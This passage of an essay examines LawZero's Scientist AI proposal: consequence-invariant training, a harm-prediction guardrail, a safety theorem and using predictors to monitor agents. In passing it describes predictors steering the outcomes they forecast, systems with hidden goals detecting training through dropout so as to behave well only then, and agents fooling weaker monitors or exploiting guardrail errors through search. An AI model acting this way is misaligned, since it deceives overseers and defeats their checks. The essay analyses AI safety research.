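In every model, larger contradictions went with larger errors, so developers can use contradictions to flag unreliable answers even when they don't know the truth. But a system can be consistently wrong or consistently deceptive. Potash's results suggest that consistency is achievable but leave open whether the new training would produce honesty.

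### Training without feedback from the world

Consequence-invariant training rules out the kind of selection through which some of Krueger and colleagues' small systems learned to influence what they predicted. Developers may still train the predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers, but they may not use the accuracy of forecasts after release even to choose between saved versions of it. They can include what happened after release in the data for a later training run, but only as an ordinary record. A company that followed this rule would give up a normal way of improving its products.

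Bengio and colleagues use symmetry to make the idea precise. In their example, a number goes up or down by 1 at each step, and if the predictor announces a chance of a rise from 25% to 75%, that becomes the actual chance. All these forecasts are accurate, so training for accuracy does not prevent the predictor from steering the number. It could push the number towards 10 by announcing 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above.

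Swapping "up" and "down" turns a predictor that steers towards 10 into one that steers towards −10. If nothing in the data distinguishes the two directions, consequence-invariant training must treat both predictors alike. A predictor unaffected by the swap could not steer towards 10 from both sides. It could still steer towards 0, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, because the swap does not move 0. A training process that favours neither 10 nor −10 might also produce a predictor that steers towards one of them by accident. To rule that out, Bengio and colleagues need a separate argument that such predictors are rare.

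### A guardrail made of predictions

A disinterested predictor would answer a poisoner as readily as a doctor, so ordinary code, called the scaffold, decides which answers to release. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing this number, the scaffold queries the predictor twice for the probability of a harm that the designers have described in plain language, once assuming that the user gets the answer and once assuming that the user doesn't.

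The guardrail compares the two probabilities by their *log-odds*, log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the chance of harm is 30% if the scaffold releases the answer, as in LawZero's example, and 1% if it doesn't. Releasing the answer then raises the odds of harm from 1:99 to 3:7, or about 42-fold, and the log-odds by 3.7. If the increase in log-odds exceeds the designers' limit, the user gets no prediction.

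Small risks can add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the odds of a disaster by 1%, together they could multiply the odds by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. That would raise odds of one in a million to about one in 50, although no single answer looked risky. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume that the guardrail also keeps the total risk low over the whole period of use. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may not be true when a doctor asks about an emergency.

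### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

The same predictor supplies both the answers and the harm estimates, so if it underestimates harm, dangerous answers will get past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if using it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. They measure this rise using the posterior, the best estimate from the data, which may differ from what would really happen.

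If training reached the posterior exactly, the system would be safe by this definition, provided that a guardrail with ideal harm estimates keeps the total risk low enough. The authors' main theorem concerns the imperfect predictors that training passes through on the way. They group predictors by training loss, so that each group contains predictors that disagree with the posterior by about the same total amount. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group among networks with random starting values, and let C be the most by which training multiplies that share within a group. Then, at every step of training,

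chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The theorem holds because the share of dangerous predictors is at most C × R in every group, and therefore across all groups. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If C is also a billion, the limit is 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Nobody can calculate R or C for a real system, so confidence in the result has to come from arguments that both are small.

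The argument about R is that serious harm usually requires many mistakes that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users by sending each of them 100 dangerous messages. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 as safe. If 1% of the predictors in a group made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

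They present this number only as an illustration, since the theorem does not assume independence. The assumption makes an enormous difference, because one flaw in a network can cause many similar mistakes. If one predictor in a million had a blind spot for a certain kind of manipulation, it could let all 10,000 messages through, and R would be at least one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can fail if the harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss hardly penalises.

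The theorem requires dangerous predictors to be rare even among the random networks that happen to have a low loss, which are already excellent predictors. The comparison with random networks can therefore mislead too, since a typical one is harmless because it can't do anything well. Random networks with a low loss are so improbable that sampling would not find any to inspect.

C depends on what training can find. Bengio uses Go to illustrate how rare skilled goal pursuit is. Perhaps one move in 100 is good, and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, so random play would succeed with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰. Go programs still win regularly because training on the results of games leads them to good moves. Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove any such signal that would lead a model towards harm.

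Removing that signal is not always enough, because a network can learn to play chess well just by predicting good moves. The danger depends on whether predicting accurately also leads towards the dangerous pattern. The proposal has an advantage here, because its dangerous pattern is underestimating harm, which the training loss penalises. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety.

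That conclusion holds only if training tests the harm estimates often enough. Otherwise, training could barely penalise errors on rare questions about harm, as with the error about the rarely opened factory valve. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give such questions a minimum weight. But we can't tell from the penalty for each mistake how often training would produce a coordinated set of mistakes, so C remains uncertain.

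The paper proposes testing its claim that R is small by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not confirm it, because the search might have missed them.

### Harms and evidence outside the theorem

Bengio and colleagues exclude from their argument people who misuse an honest predictor, several predictors that interact, and agents that somebody builds on top of one. They also exclude honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. This last exclusion is large because if the data contain no sign that a new technology is dangerous, the posterior will underestimate the danger, and even a guardrail that matches the posterior perfectly will let the technology through.

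The case is so far mostly theoretical, and the 2026 paper leaves testing its main assumptions to future work. In April 2026 Bengio described two kinds of experiment. LawZero could train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It could also train a larger existing model further with the new method. That model would be more useful, but the theorem would not apply to it, because the theorem assumes that training starts from random values.

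In LawZero's early work, most of the open models it tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little additional training on anything. Bengio suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. This makes it hard to tell from benchmark scores whether training the models for honesty reduces their real ability.

LawZero has also published work on whether existing models can recognise noise added to their internal activity. One type, dropout, is common in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use it to tell when it is being trained. A system with hidden goals could use such a signal to behave well only during training. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI.

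### From rating moves to playing them

A chess engine prefers winning to losing, while a network that has only learned to classify chess moves has no such preference. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues use a similar contrast between engines and classifiers in *The Scientist AI* to explain how a system can be intelligent without having goals. But if the network rates each move by its chance of winning, adding a line of code that plays the highest-rated move is enough to make a chess player, with no change to the network. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that scaffolding can easily give goals to a language model that has none.

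The best reply is that the goal is then written in code that people can read and change, rather than hidden among a network's billions of numbers. This helps, because an inspector can see what goal the system has been given. But an inspector who reads "play the move most likely to win" still cannot tell which moves the system will play, or what it will sacrifice to win.

Scientist AI still needs the search that Yudkowsky considered unavoidable, and the component that proposes explanations does much of it. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that this component doesn't need to be neutral, because a neutral predictor checks what it proposes. They compare the component to a mathematician who offers a proof to a sceptical reader. The comparison works best where a good argument is easier to check than to find, and is weaker for a long plan whose flaws show only after somebody has carried it out.

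Fornasiere and colleagues also suggest two limits on a public version of the system. Users could ask only about facts, and not about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in their place. The second limit would prevent users from getting an expert's plans, but it would also exclude many ordinary forecasts, such as whether a government will pass a law. The system would still need its guardrail, because the toxin question doesn't involve an expert.

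Another objection is that a forecaster must either ignore its own influence, which makes it less accurate, or account for it, which may give it a reason to steer events. Scientist AI is meant to avoid this problem by estimating what would follow from each possible announcement. This works only if the estimates are accurate, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. The data contain no cases in which a new and unusually trusted predictor announced something, so the predictor has to extrapolate from other forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. No one knows whether what the predictor learns from such situations would apply to elections and financial markets.

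### Competing with agents

The commercial objection is that these designs don't matter if other companies build agents anyway. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, thinks this was the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI until recently. Bengio agrees that the world is demanding agents, and has two answers to the objection.

In the short term, companies could use the predictor to monitor agents they don't fully trust. To block a harmful action, a monitor only needs to predict the harm, so it doesn't need goals of its own. Bengio sees problems with both types of monitor companies use now. A small classifier may be easy for a smarter agent to fool, and a full language model may itself be dishonest. A predictor trained differently would at least be less likely to share the agent's faults.

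Bengio's guardrail compares the results of allowing an action with those of blocking it, unlike the critic that made agents fail in the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues. The guardrail's accuracy would depend on how much information the data contain about cases where someone stopped an agent.

Bengio's longer-term answer is to build safer agents from the predictor. Code would query it for the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose actions accordingly. This is planning by search, which tends to exploit the guardrail's errors. Suppose the predictor wrongly but confidently rates one harmful action in a million as safe. Ordinary users would seldom come across such an action, but a search through 10 million harmful actions would include about ten of them, and would choose one if the predictor rated it most likely to achieve the user's goal.

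Bengio recognises the danger and proposes training a single network both to choose actions and to estimate harm, while keeping it from optimising hard wherever its harm estimates are uncertain. That should help if the network can detect where its estimates are unreliable. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, however, the model's own scores barely distinguished plans that worked from plans that had stopped working. Bengio says that similar mathematics can provide guarantees for agents, but the 2026 paper does not include such guarantees, and LawZero describes agents as a current research direction.

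A similar approach could answer Gwern's point about learning. Bengio distinguishes between predicting as well as possible from existing data and choosing which new data to collect. A good predictor can estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce its uncertainty, and a scaffold can pick the most informative one that passes the guardrail. The combined system would have many of an agent's advantages in learning, but it would also be an agent, so its safety would depend on the guardrail and scaffold as well as the predictor.

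The need for computing power is another obstacle. Wiblin estimates that monitoring an agent with an equally capable predictor would roughly double the computing power needed for training. Bengio thinks a monitor could be smaller because its task is narrower, but that an agent built from the predictor would need about as much computing power as the leading models. He expects Scientist AI to reason better than current systems, which would give companies a commercial reason to adopt it. Wiblin doubts this because companies would presumably already be investing in the approach if it made AI more capable. Bengio replies that companies had not yet seen the mathematics, and that competition keeps them focused mostly on small improvements to their current methods.

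Critics also worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late. Training a leading model from scratch would cost billions of dollars, while LawZero hopes to raise hundreds of millions. Bengio therefore wants to start with a rough version, the one companies could adopt soonest, and use it as a monitor to gain time. That version probably wouldn't meet the theorem's conditions, so it would have no mathematical guarantee.
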